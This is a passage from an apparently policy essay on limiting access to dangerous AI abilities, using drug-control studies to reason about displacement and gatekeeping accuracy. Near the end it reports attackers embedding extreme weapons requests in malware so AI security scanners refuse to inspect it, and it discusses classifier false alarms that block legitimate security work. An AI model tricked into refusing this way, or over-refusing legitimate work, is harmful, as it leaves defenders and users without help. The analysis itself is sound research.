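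Garrity also questions how dangerous the flaws are, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued ones that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. That figure is hard to interpret, since attackers may have had no use for the rest, or defenders may have repaired them in time. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected in the spring that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic withheld them to follow the usual practice of giving maintainers up to 90 days before publishing a flaw, but the secrecy makes the project's benefits hard to judge.

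In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It offered open-source projects free scans on request and said it would send engineers to help protect systems such as power grids. It had already set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source security and begun to let business customers use Mythos to scan their own code and suggest repairs, but not give the model other instructions. This restricted access could help far more defenders than Glasswing, which had about 200 members. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools.

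The restriction seems to have held for a while. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved Mythos or the closely related Fable, and it was an attempt to train another model on their answers. The paper covers only notable cases that Anthropic detected, so there may have been others.

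### Attacks that outpace defences

Critics of relying on defence argue that some attacks will always be faster than the defences against them. A criminal needs to find only one flaw that a company hasn't repaired. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations expect AI-assisted attackers to overwhelm many defenders in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The problem could be worse in biology, because a new virus could spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine.

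Governments are often slow to prepare, too. The US screening policy will take full effect more than two years after the original deadline for issuing it. If other biological models catch up as quickly as Anthropic expected its rivals to catch up in hacking, the adaptation buffer could end before the screening rules begin.

Toner accepts much of this. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". But she argues that trying to restrict these abilities permanently would still be worse, because it would require ever more surveillance and eventually fail. She therefore supports temporary limits on access while defenders prepare. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

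Defenders can prepare without knowing exactly which attack is coming. A second sign-in check can stop someone who has stolen a password with a new kind of phishing message, and offline backups let a hospital recover from an attack that exploits an unknown flaw. Masks and better ventilation reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including new ones. But these measures may not prevent an epidemic, so a developer that finds its model can help someone start one still has good reason to withhold that ability, even if it expects another model to have it within a year.

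## Whether restricted users switch to something worse: evidence from drug controls

When a government or company restricts a dangerous product, some users give up and others switch to a substitute, which researchers call displacement. If enough people switch to something dangerous enough, the control does more harm than good. Displacement is much easier to study among drug users than among people who misuse AI, because death certificates list the drugs involved and US drug companies must report their shipments to the DEA.

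Suppose a control removes harm R from one product. A share s of the use behind that harm moves to a substitute that is k times as harmful. The control takes away R but adds back R × s × k, so:

change in total harm = R(sk − 1)

The control backfires when sk is greater than 1. The numbers below are illustrative, with R as deaths per year.

| Case | R | s | k | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
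| Few users switch to a worse drug | 400 | 0.1 | 4 | −240 |
| More users switch to a worse drug | 400 | 0.3 | 4 | +80 |
| Everyone switches to an equally harmful drug | 400 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone switches to a drug half as harmful | 400 | 1 | 0.5 | −200 |

If the substitute is four times as harmful as the original, the control backfires once more than a quarter of the use moves to it. If the substitute is no more harmful, the control can't backfire in this way, though it may achieve nothing.

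The model is too simple in two respects. The people who switch are often the heaviest users, who account for more than their share of the harm, but the model represents them as average users. It also holds k fixed, although a large influx of new customers can change what dealers sell and make the substitute more dangerous for everyone who buys it.

### The 2010 change to OxyContin

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid oxycodone. Each pill releases its dose over 12 hours, so it holds much more of the drug than an ordinary painkiller. This attracted people who knew how to defeat the slow release. On 5 August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pill without public notice, and four days later it began shipping only a version designed to deter abuse. By the following June the old pill made up less than 2 per cent of OxyContin prescriptions.

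The change reduced misuse of OxyContin. In a national survey, reported misuse of the drug fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, however, heroin deaths more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tested whether the new pill caused the rise. Purdue had changed the pill everywhere at once, so they had no unaffected state to use for comparison. Instead they compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been between 2004 and 2009, when the yearly rate ranged from 0.26 per cent of people in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been highest. In its simplest form, the model for state i in year t is:

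heroin death rate<sub>i,t</sub> = state effect<sub>i</sub> + year effect<sub>t</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> × earlier misuse rate<sub>i</sub> + error<sub>i,t</sub>

The state effect absorbs lasting differences between states, and the year effect absorbs nationwide changes, such as those in the price of heroin. The number of interest, δ<sub>t</sub>, measures how much higher heroin deaths were in year t, relative to 2009, for each extra percentage point of earlier misuse.

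Before the change, δ<sub>t</sub> was close to zero. States with a lot of OxyContin misuse had no more heroin deaths than other states, and their heroin deaths weren't rising any faster. From 2011 the high-misuse states had more heroin deaths, and the gap widened every year to 2013. For each extra percentage point of misuse before the change, misuse fell by 0.8 points more and there were 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point of misuse that the new pill removed.

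Alpert and colleagues also estimated that the new pill caused as much as 80 per cent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The heroin death rate roughly doubled in that period, but their model predicts a rise of only 21 per cent in a state where nobody had misused OxyContin. No such state existed, so the estimate relies on extrapolating beyond the data and is less secure than the comparison between states.

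The main rival explanation for the rise in heroin deaths is some other change in 2010, such as new prescription databases or Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone. Those changes would have affected all prescription opioids, but misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise once Alpert and colleagues accounted for OxyContin misuse. Leaving out Florida, or Florida and the two states thought to have bought most from its clinics, changed the result only modestly.

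Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as the point at which a trend changed and picked the month that fitted best. The best fit was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks showed a significant downturn in that quarter, so a general change in doctors' habits is an unlikely cause.

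They then sorted states into four groups by past oxycodone shipments and past heroin deaths, using the deaths as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states that were high on both measures. The combined death rate from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the change than before in three of the groups, but there was no improvement in the group that was high on both. The same pill therefore seems to have had a better effect where the substitute was hard to find.

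Nationally, Evans and colleagues could not rule out that each prescription opioid death prevented was offset by a heroin death. Alpert and colleagues found no fall in total overdose deaths over three years. Both sets of estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest fall or rise in total deaths.

Survey and overdose figures give rough values for the displacement model. Both papers cite a survey of people in treatment, in which about a third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those had chosen heroin. That makes s about 0.23. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15 per cent of recreational painkiller users die of an opioid overdose each year, against 0.5 per cent of heroin users, so k is about 3.3. The product is 0.77, so the model predicts that the change would have saved some lives. The death records suggest a product nearer 1.

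The survey might understate the problem, because people who switched were probably at higher risk than the average painkiller user. They were also new to heroin, which perhaps put them at higher risk than the average heroin user. But the survey might overstate the problem, since people in treatment are more dependent than most. These inputs are too rough to clearly distinguish 0.77 from 1.

### The dispute over long-run effects

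Supporters of the new pill could reasonably have hoped for better results later. Existing users might switch to heroin, but fewer people would start misusing OxyContin, so fewer would eventually move on to heroin. Evans and colleagues thought this effect was plausible but small, and estimated that it would eventually prevent perhaps 120 deaths a year. They also warned that the benefit could take a long time to appear, because people addicted to heroin who die of an overdose do so on average five to ten years after starting.

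Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison between states to 2017 and found that the more exposed states fared worse. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly illegally made fentanyl, began rising faster in those states in 2013, and deaths involving cocaine later did the same. For a state with exposure one standard deviation higher, they estimate 4.7 more overdose deaths of all kinds per 100,000 people in 2017.

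Powell and Pacula suggest that the new pill enlarged the illegal market, and dealers met the extra demand with fentanyl, which is cheap and extremely strong. Some of it ended up in cocaine, either deliberately or by accident. Consistent with this, cocaine deaths without a synthetic opioid hardly changed with exposure. If they are right, the change harmed people who had never used OxyContin, and the simple model leaves out that harm because it counts only people who switch. They also saw no sign that fewer people were becoming dependent. First-time admissions for heroin treatment rose more in the exposed states.

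For the country as a whole, Powell and Pacula estimate that the change added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling the 2017 rate. This estimate is much less certain than the finding that exposed states fared worse. It again relies on a comparison with a hypothetical country with no OxyContin misuse, and it implies that overdoses would otherwise have started to fall, which they acknowledge could be a result of extrapolating too far. Fentanyl may also have reached some states early for other reasons. For example, dealers east of the Mississippi mostly sold powdered heroin, which is easier to mix with fentanyl than the black tar heroin common in the west.

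Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, dispute even the short-run account. They used shipment records, released by a court to the Washington Post, that separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone. OxyContin made up only 3 per cent of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or about 20 per cent after adjusting for pill strength, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that it still dominated the market. Nearly all the other oxycodone pills had no abuse deterrent.

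Zhang and Guth compared metropolitan areas and estimate that generic oxycodone replaced 68 per cent of the lost OxyContin sales in areas where OxyContin misuse had been high. Heroin deaths later rose in places with high exposure to the generic drug, not to OxyContin, and the rise was not statistically significant until 2012. When they left the generic drug out of their calculations, they got the earlier researchers' result. They conclude that the new pill had no overall effect on heroin or opioid deaths, because most people who wanted oxycodone could still get it.

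This is a serious challenge, but it leaves the sharp turn in heroin deaths in September 2010 without an obvious cause. Zhang and Guth suggest that more heroin reached the market and that fentanyl later made it deadlier. Other evidence also supports them. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites studies in which people had begun moving from prescription opioids to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, but argue that this doesn't explain why the trend changed so abruptly.

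The researchers agree that the new pill did not measurably reduce total opioid deaths. That alone is a poor result for one of the largest cuts ever made to the supply of a misused medicine. There is good but contested evidence that the pill caused a large part of the early heroin deaths, and weaker evidence that it caused much of the fentanyl epidemic.

One reason for the poor return is that the control could prevent only some of the harm, so R in the model was small to begin with. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, which discusses whether Canada should require such pills, notes that most Canadian opioid deaths did not involve the forms of misuse the pills deter.

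### Opana ER

Some OxyContin users first moved to another prescription drug, Opana ER. This slow-release pill, made by Endo, contained oxymorphone, an opioid about twice as strong as oxycodone. It had few users before August 2010. Its use roughly doubled over the next 18 months, replacing about 41 per cent of the lost OxyContin, according to *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023). Opana ER replaced nearly all of the lost OxyContin in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but only about 3 per cent in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii.

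Endo brought out a crush-resistant version of Opana ER in February 2012, and use of the drug fell back to its earlier level. Graham and colleagues found that where Opana ER had been popular, deaths from prescription opioids kept rising after OxyContin was reformulated, and heroin deaths rose sharply only after Opana ER was reformulated too. Researchers who looked at OxyContin alone had attributed both increases to it.

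Graham and colleagues then estimated that if nobody had moved to Opana ER, prescription opioid deaths would have grown by 3 per cent between 2009 and 2016 instead of 41 per cent, and heroin deaths by 231 per cent instead of 343 per cent. These figures probably overstate Opana ER's effect, because Graham and colleagues assumed that its users would not have found another opioid. They also disagree with Zhang and Guth about which drugs people switched to. Both teams used the released shipment records, but Graham and colleagues compared states instead of metropolitan areas and saw no shift towards other oxycodone products.

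The new Opana ER also changed how people took the drug. It was harder to snort but did not reliably prevent injection, so the FDA refused to allow some of the label claims Endo wanted. Graham and colleagues cite public-health reports that more users began injecting. These reports link the pill to a 2015 HIV outbreak in Indiana, spread through shared needles, and to cases of a potentially fatal blood disorder associated with an ingredient in the coating. Endo withdrew the pill in 2017 at the FDA's request. Here the worse substitute was another way of using the same product, so a regulator that counted only prescriptions would have missed the harm and judged the new pill a success.

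### Rules on prescribing and buying

Abuse-deterrent pills change the drug without changing the rules for patients. Scheduling and purchase limits restrict access to an unchanged drug, and under these controls the doctor or the drug maker, rather than the user, can be the first to switch to a substitute.

In 2014 the DEA moved hydrocodone, a widely prescribed opioid, from Schedule III to Schedule II, which ended refills. *Kratom Use Within the Context of the Evolving Opioid Crisis* lists the change among the federal responses to rising overdoses. Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton (2016) counted 22 per cent fewer prescriptions for hydrocodone combination products over the next year, and attributed about three quarters of the drop to the loss of refills. Prescriptions for other opioids rose by about 5 per cent. Some doctors evidently prescribed a substitute, but other opioids did not replace most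 of the lost hydrocodone prescriptions.

Prescription counts don't include illegal purchases, however. Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018) studied anonymous online drug markets and estimated that by mid-2016 prescription opioids made up 13.7 per cent of US sales there, about double the share expected without the rescheduling. They saw no similar rise in other countries. These markets were a small part of the illegal trade, so the finding is better evidence that some displacement occurred than of its size.

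From January 1989, New York required doctors to prescribe benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives that includes diazepam, on a three-part form, with one copy going to the state. Weintraub, Singh and colleagues (1991) found that benzodiazepine prescriptions fell by 44 per cent in a year, compared with 9 per cent nationally. But doctors turned to older sedatives that were less effective and more dangerous in overdose. Prescriptions for meprobamate rose by 125 per cent and for chloral hydrate by 136 per cent, while elsewhere in the country they were flat or falling.

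Those percentages look alarming partly because few patients had been taking the older drugs. Suppose doctors wrote 100 fewer benzodiazepine prescriptions and ten more for older sedatives. Total harm would rise only if an older sedative was more than ten times as dangerous as a benzodiazepine. Weintraub and colleagues counted prescriptions, not deaths, so their figures don't show whether the rule did harm overall. They do show that extra paperwork for one drug can push cautious doctors towards a worse one.

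Limits on pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that illegal laboratories turn into methamphetamine, were aimed at producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied what happened when the US government shut down major suppliers of such ingredients in 1995. The price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from about 90 to 20 per cent, and hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved. But the price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions returned most of the way within 18 months.

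Later laws put cold medicines behind the pharmacy counter and limited how much each customer could buy. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) found that these laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by about a third, with no detectable change in how much of the drug people used. Large producers with other sources could supply the same customers. Alpert and colleagues summarise this research as a case of makers replacing regulated ingredients with unregulated ones, so that users need not switch. The laws still benefited people living next to home laboratories, which often catch fire and leave toxic waste.

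### Smaller packs of paracetamol

In September 1998, Britain introduced a much weaker control. Because people were using paracetamol, a common painkiller, in suicide attempts, the government limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Buyers did not have to show identification and could buy more at another shop. Based on the pseudoephedrine laws, one might expect these limits to have no effect.

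In *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol* (2013), Hawton and colleagues followed the results of smaller packs for over 11 years. They estimated 17 fewer suicides and undetermined deaths from paracetamol per quarter in England and Wales than the earlier trend predicted, a 43 per cent reduction, or about 765 fewer deaths in all. Suicides by other methods did not rise to offset this. Registrations for liver transplants because of paracetamol fell by 61 per cent, though the number of transplants performed did not fall significantly.

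Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007) noted that poisoning deaths from several other drugs had fallen at about the same time, so something besides pack size may have been responsible. Bateman and colleagues (2006) found no lasting fall in paracetamol deaths in Scotland, where the same limits applied. Hawton and colleagues addressed the first problem by adjusting for the decline in other poisonings and in suicide generally, which left most of their estimate intact. But the whole country adopted the limits together, leaving no untreated group for comparison, and the Scottish result is hard to dismiss. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the 43 per cent estimate suggests.

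If the limits did work, it was probably because many overdoses are impulsive. A person in a sudden crisis often takes whatever is in the house, and smaller packs mean there is less to take. Buying more takes time, during which the crisis may pass. But for someone dependent on opioids, the need is just as strong the next morning and returns every day until they find a supply or get treatment.

### Which misusers of AI are likely to switch

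Dependence probably explains more of the difference between these cases than the strictness of the control does. Most people who misuse painkillers never move to heroin. Evans and colleagues found that fewer than 1 per cent of recent recreational users had ever tried it. Research cited in *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* found that the odds of heroin problems were about 40 times higher among people already dependent on prescription painkillers. A control that deters most users can therefore still fail if the minority who switch are the ones most likely to die.

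Whether users switch to something worse also depends on planning and on the substitute's price and danger. After adjusting for inflation, the price of a gram of pure heroin fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500 by 2012, and in some places dealers delivered it. When Britain withdrew co-proxamol, by contrast, the alternatives in the medicine cabinet were generally less deadly in overdose.

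Applying this to AI is inference, since the drug studies can't show how people who misuse AI behave. Still, some likely matches are these:

- A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate resembles the impulsive paracetamol user. Small obstacles should help, but only if every easy source has them.
- A professional fraudster or hacker resembles the methamphetamine producer. Their income depends on a steady supply of tools, and they can replace one input with another. Controls on a single model are likely to raise their costs for a while and then wear off.
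- Someone planning a biological attack has time to search, so s may be close to 1. A control then works mainly by leaving no good substitute, as the DEA's campaign against Quaaludes did.

The case for controls is stronger for AI than for heroin in one respect, because the substitute for a restricted model is usually weaker, such as an open-weight model some months behind. If k is below 1, displacement reduces the benefit of the control but can't turn it into a net harm.

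The host's monitoring can change that, because k depends on how much harm remains after each product's safeguards. Suppose a misuser with free use of the best model would do 100 units of harm, and the host's monitoring prevents 70 of them. An unmonitored open model that is half as useful allows 50. The weaker model is then more dangerous, with a k of 50 ÷ 30, or about 1.7. If the host closes the service and 80 per cent of misusers move to the open model, sk is about 1.3 and total harm rises by a third. If only half move, harm falls by about 17 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a developer should be more reluctant to shut down a well-monitored service than a poorly monitored one.

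The fentanyl findings suggest a further, speculative risk. People whom hosts turn away might support a market in unmonitored models that later attracts users who would never have looked for such models. Honest users, such as security researchers and biologists, could also support that market if refusals drive many of them to it.

The drug researchers mainly advise dealing with close substitutes together. Alpert and colleagues favour controls that cover several drugs at once, along with treatment that reduces demand. Graham and colleagues would steer dependent users towards methadone and buprenorphine, opioids that doctors prescribe to treat addiction. An AI developer has no equivalent treatment for fraudsters, but it can offer verified accounts to researchers whose requests were refused. It can also coordinate the timing of its restrictions with rivals whose models are about as capable, so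 that people turned away by one company don't get the same help from another.

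## Whether gatekeepers can tell legitimate users from others

An AI company that offers verified accounts to researchers has to tell them apart from people posing as researchers. If misuse is rare, even an accurate check will mostly refuse the wrong people. Take a million applicants for a restricted model, of whom 100 intend harm, and a check that passes 95 per cent of legitimate applicants and stops 90 per cent of malicious ones. The company refuses 49,995 legitimate users and 90 malicious ones, and admits the other 10 malicious ones. The chance that a refused applicant is malicious is:

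90 ÷ (90 + 49,995) = 0.0018, or about 1 in 560

That rate is 18 times the rate among all applicants, but the company would still be wrong to treat the people it refuses as suspects. Whether the check is worth having depends on how common misuse is and how much damage each misuser would do. The dollar figures here are invented.

| Per million applicants | Rare, petty misuse | Rare, severe misuse | Common, petty misuse |
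|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants | 100 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Expected harm from each | $1,000 | $1 million | $1,000 |
| Malicious applicants stopped | 90 | 90 | 18,000 |
| Malicious applicants admitted | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate applicants refused | 49,995 | 49,995 | 49,000 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 0.2% | 0.2% | 27% |
| Harm prevented per legitimate applicant refused | $1.80 | $1,800 | $367 |

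The last row gives the break-even cost of wrongly refusing someone. If the actual cost is lower, the check does more good than harm. The check fails this test when misuse is rare and petty, because filling in the form alone probably costs an applicant more than $1.80 in time. When petty misuse is common, the same check looks reasonable, and the company can later ban many of the 2,000 people the check missed.

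Rare, severe misuse is harder to prevent by checking users. The check may well be worthwhile, but it doesn't make the model safe. If each malicious user who gets in has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, admitting all 100 gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, and admitting only ten still gives almost 10 per cent. Few people would accept that risk of an epidemic, so the company would also have to monitor users after admitting them or withhold the ability altogether.

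A company can reduce wrongful refusals by giving fewer people a reason to apply. If only 10,000 people apply, including all 100 malicious users, the same check wrongly refuses 495 people instead of 49,995, and 15 per cent of its refusals are correct. This is a good argument for access tiers that let people do ordinary work without applying.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how accurate their checks are. Medicine has used gatekeepers for much longer, and researchers have measured how well some of them performed.

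### Prescription databases

Almost every US state has a prescription drug monitoring programme, a database in which pharmacies record the controlled drugs they dispense. Before prescribing an opioid, a doctor can use it to check whether several other doctors have recently prescribed opioids to the same patient. Officials hoped this would stop "doctor shopping", in which someone collects prescriptions from many doctors at once.

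At first, few doctors checked prescription drug monitoring databases. A year after Florida set up its voluntary database, fewer than one doctor in ten had created a login (Buchmueller and Carey 2017, *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*). When New York made the check compulsory in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

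Buchmueller and Carey studied patients in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people, between 2007 and 2013. Prescription databases that doctors were not required to check had no effect on signs of misuse. In the ten states that required doctors to check, the share of patients with opioid prescriptions from five or more doctors fell by 8 per cent, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by over 15 per cent. The requirement had no effect on prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, so a general change in medical habits is unlikely to explain the declines.

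Doctors' suspicions are apparently not a reliable guide to which patients they should check. Three of the states required a check only when a doctor already suspected the patient, while five required one for nearly every opioid prescription, and those five laws did the most to reduce excessive quantities. Ukert and Polsky (2023) similarly found that only the broadest requirements reduced opioid prescribing after emergency visits.

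However, catching doctor shoppers did not clearly prevent overdoses. Buchmueller and Carey found no statistically significant fall in opioid poisonings. Patients in states with compulsory checks also got more of their opioids from doctors in other states, whose databases were mostly not connected to their home state's.

Later research is mixed. *Efficacy of interventions targeted at physician prescribers of opioids*, a survey of earlier reviews, reports some evidence that compulsory use of prescription databases works better than voluntary use, but calls for more research on which features matter. *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events* (Constantin, Waljee and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 600,000 operations on older patients and compared 21 states that introduced compulsory checks in 2017 or 2018 with ten that had none. The checks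 made no significant difference to how often surgeons prescribed opioids, how much they prescribed or how many patients came to harm. One likely reason is that 57 per cent of the operations were on patients who had taken no opioids in the previous six months, so a check would have shown the surgeon no recent opioid use.

Where compulsory checks reduced prescribing, better identification of misusers may not have been the main cause. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, studied emergency departments in Kentucky, where prescribing fell sharply after the state required checks. It fell even for patients with no recent opioid history, whose records could not have counted against them. They estimate that the nuisance of logging in explains 69 per cent of the fall and the information in the database 31 per cent. This split assumes that, among patients with similar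 diagnoses, the nuisance deters doctors equally whatever the patient's opioid history.

The nuisance seems to have reduced inappropriate prescribing. Patients without a recent opioid history were as likely as before to get opioids for a fracture but much less likely to get them for lower back pain, for which opioids are usually inappropriate. This worked because the doctor bore the nuisance and knew what was wrong with the patient. In an AI programme the applicant bears it, so a hobbyist with a minor project may give up, while someone planning a lucrative theft may be willing to spend an afternoon on paperwork.

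### Restrictions on fast-acting fentanyl

Some fentanyl medicines come as lozenges, tablets or sprays that act within minutes. The FDA approved them only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients whose bodies are already used to opioids, because any dose could dangerously slow breathing in people who aren't used to them. From March 2012, an FDA safety program called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) required doctors, pharmacists and patients to certify that they understood this before prescribing, dispensing or using the medicines.

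*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) draws on 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the programme, obtained under freedom-of-information law. Most doctors knew that only opioid-tolerant patients could have the drug. In a survey after the first year, only 12 per cent wrongly said that other patients could have it. But insurance claims in the fourth year showed that 51 per cent of patients (12,916 of 25,322) were not tolerant. A year later the figure ranged from 35 to 55 per cent, depending on the product.

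The manufacturers, who ran the programme, were supposed to find and remove doctors who broke the rules. They relied on sources such as reports to their call centre and their own enrolment records. Over five years they reported no prescriptions to unsuitable patients and no removals of doctors. In 2017 the FDA concluded that the programme was failing to meet its overall goal.

The FDA itself had weakened the check. Manufacturers and some doctors complained that the enrolment form restricted clinical judgement, so the agency replaced the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant" with one that the doctor understood what tolerance means. After that, a doctor could truthfully sign the form for a patient who wasn't tolerant.

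*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) reached a more favourable conclusion using Medicare records from 2010 to 2014. Before the programme, about 30 per cent of first prescriptions for these drugs went to patients without known tolerance. That share dropped by more than a fifth when the programme began and kept falling by about 2 per cent a month. Total prescribing fell by 27 per cent at first, then began rising again after about a year. The share of prescriptions going to patients without cancer, which was 72 per cent over the whole period, did not clearly change.

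The two papers disagree partly because they define tolerance differently. Rollman and colleagues counted patients as non-tolerant if they had not been taking enough opioids immediately before the fentanyl prescription. Fleischman and colleagues looked back as far as 90 days and counted patients as non-tolerant only if their average dose was too low over every period checked. The REMS probably kept some of the drug from the patients most at risk, but many unsuitable patients still got it from doctors who had completed the training.

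### Pill mills and suspicious orders

Sometimes the gatekeeper is the source of the problem. The doctors at Florida's pill mills generally held valid licences and DEA registrations, so checking their credentials would have revealed nothing wrong, but they dispensed abnormally large amounts of drugs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in 2014 that 98 of the 100 US doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices in 2010 were in Florida.

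Drug wholesalers were in a good position to notice suspicious orders because they knew how much each clinic or pharmacy bought, and the law required them to report such orders. In 2017 the wholesaler McKesson agreed to pay $150 million to settle federal claims that it had failed to do so. According to the Justice Department, its Colorado business processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs over five years and reported 16 as suspicious.

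Florida eventually acted against the clinics rather than their customers. It required pain clinics to register, stopped most doctors from dispensing strong opioids in their offices and joined federal agents in raiding clinics. The CDC found that oxycodone deaths in the state fell by 52 per cent between 2010 and 2012. The abuse-deterrent OxyContin came onto the market in the same period, so the fall can't all be attributed to the crackdown.

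A verified security firm could operate like a pill mill by running AI requests for anyone who paid. Its registration documents would look normal, but its usage might not, since a small firm that tests hundreds of unrelated companies each week would stand out much as pill mills did.

### What an identity check establishes

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who want OpenAI's trusted access must go through government ID and know-your-customer checks. Such checks can show that an applicant is a real person who matches the ID. They also make it harder for someone to return after a ban and give investigators a name if something goes wrong, which presumably deters some people from applying.

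Identity checks don't show what the applicant plans to do. When OpenAI introduced ID checks for organisations using its models in 2025, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the company was verifying organisations rather than individual users, and that dealing with misuse also required profiling how people behave.

Checks on organisations have a similar weakness, because people can set up an organisation as a disguise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banning accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a group of experts based in Israel. Its operators had filled its website with copied academic work and hidden their Russian origins. In October OpenAI banned accounts behind another Russian operation. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports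 that the operatives had set up a research centre on relations between India and Latin America and recruited local researchers, who apparently did honest work without knowing whom they worked for.

These operatives used ChatGPT and, as far as OpenAI reports, had not applied for verified access, so the cases aren't failures of verification. But any of the centre's researchers could have passed an identity check and sincerely described a legitimate project.

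Anthropic tries to make such a disguise harder by asking for evidence it can check independently. It tells applicants to its Cyber Verification Program that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and that links to public registries and certification directories will speed up the review. A front organisation will struggle to obtain a recognised security accreditation, but an established firm with one dishonest employee will have all the right documents.

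For some conditions, Anthropic relies only on the applicant's own statement. Organisations attest that they have the required security controls, and in-house testing teams confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. The fentanyl programme also relied on signed statements, and half the patients were unsuitable. Anthropic is more likely than that programme to discover a false statement, if someone reviews what the customer later asks the model to do.

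### False alarms in security work

Sebastian van de Meer, a security researcher who runs a German technical blog, was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September when a classifier stopped an answer and a weaker model took over. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), he writes that he had not been attempting any offensive security work. The same thing had happened a few times while he was tracing a crash in the FreeBSD operating system. He notes that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

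Van de Meer applied for verification the same day, offering his blog and public profiles as evidence. He still thinks Anthropic is right to have the barrier and says he would worry more if it didn't exist. A false alarm does less harm if the host passes the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, so the host can tolerate more false alarms.

Anthropic warns approved members that, even after verification, they may face refusals and blocks in work their tier permits. The help page for OpenAI's programme also has a section on unexpected safety messages.

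Checks on people are sometimes wrong too. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a large company reports that Anthropic approved them instantly, but OpenAI rejected their application to do personal research even though they had passed its ID check. OpenAI's support staff said they could not escalate the case. This is one person's account, and the researcher suspected a software fault, but it shows why applicants need a way to appeal. If the company in the opening example gave everyone it refused a second, independent check of the same accuracy, wrongful refusals would fall from 49,995 to about 2,500. It would also admit nine more malicious applicants, which matters little if the ability is useful mainly for petty fraud but a great deal if it could help start an epidemic.

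Attackers have begun to exploit overcautious models. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google found malicious software containing extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The requests were probably meant to make AI security scanners refuse to examine the software and miss the harmful code. A host that tunes its classifiers to block more requests can therefore make some attacks easier.

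### Misuse that developers found and banned

The main AI companies publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Much of what they describe is ordinary crime and propaganda:

- OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026) lists romance fraud, fake investments and false police threats among its schemes.
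- OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, also covers an Iranian operation that invented journalists and used them to plant articles.
- Google found a suspected Chinese espionage group using its Gemini models to design an automated tool for breaking into computer networks. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets before it had a working tool, according to SiliconANGLE.
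- Anthropic's 2026 report, discussed earlier, includes only one case that involved its most capable models.

The Chinese group's project shows how hard it is to judge a user's purpose from a request. Penetration testers build tools to automate the same early steps of an attack, and Anthropic's Red Team tier allows approved firms to build them.

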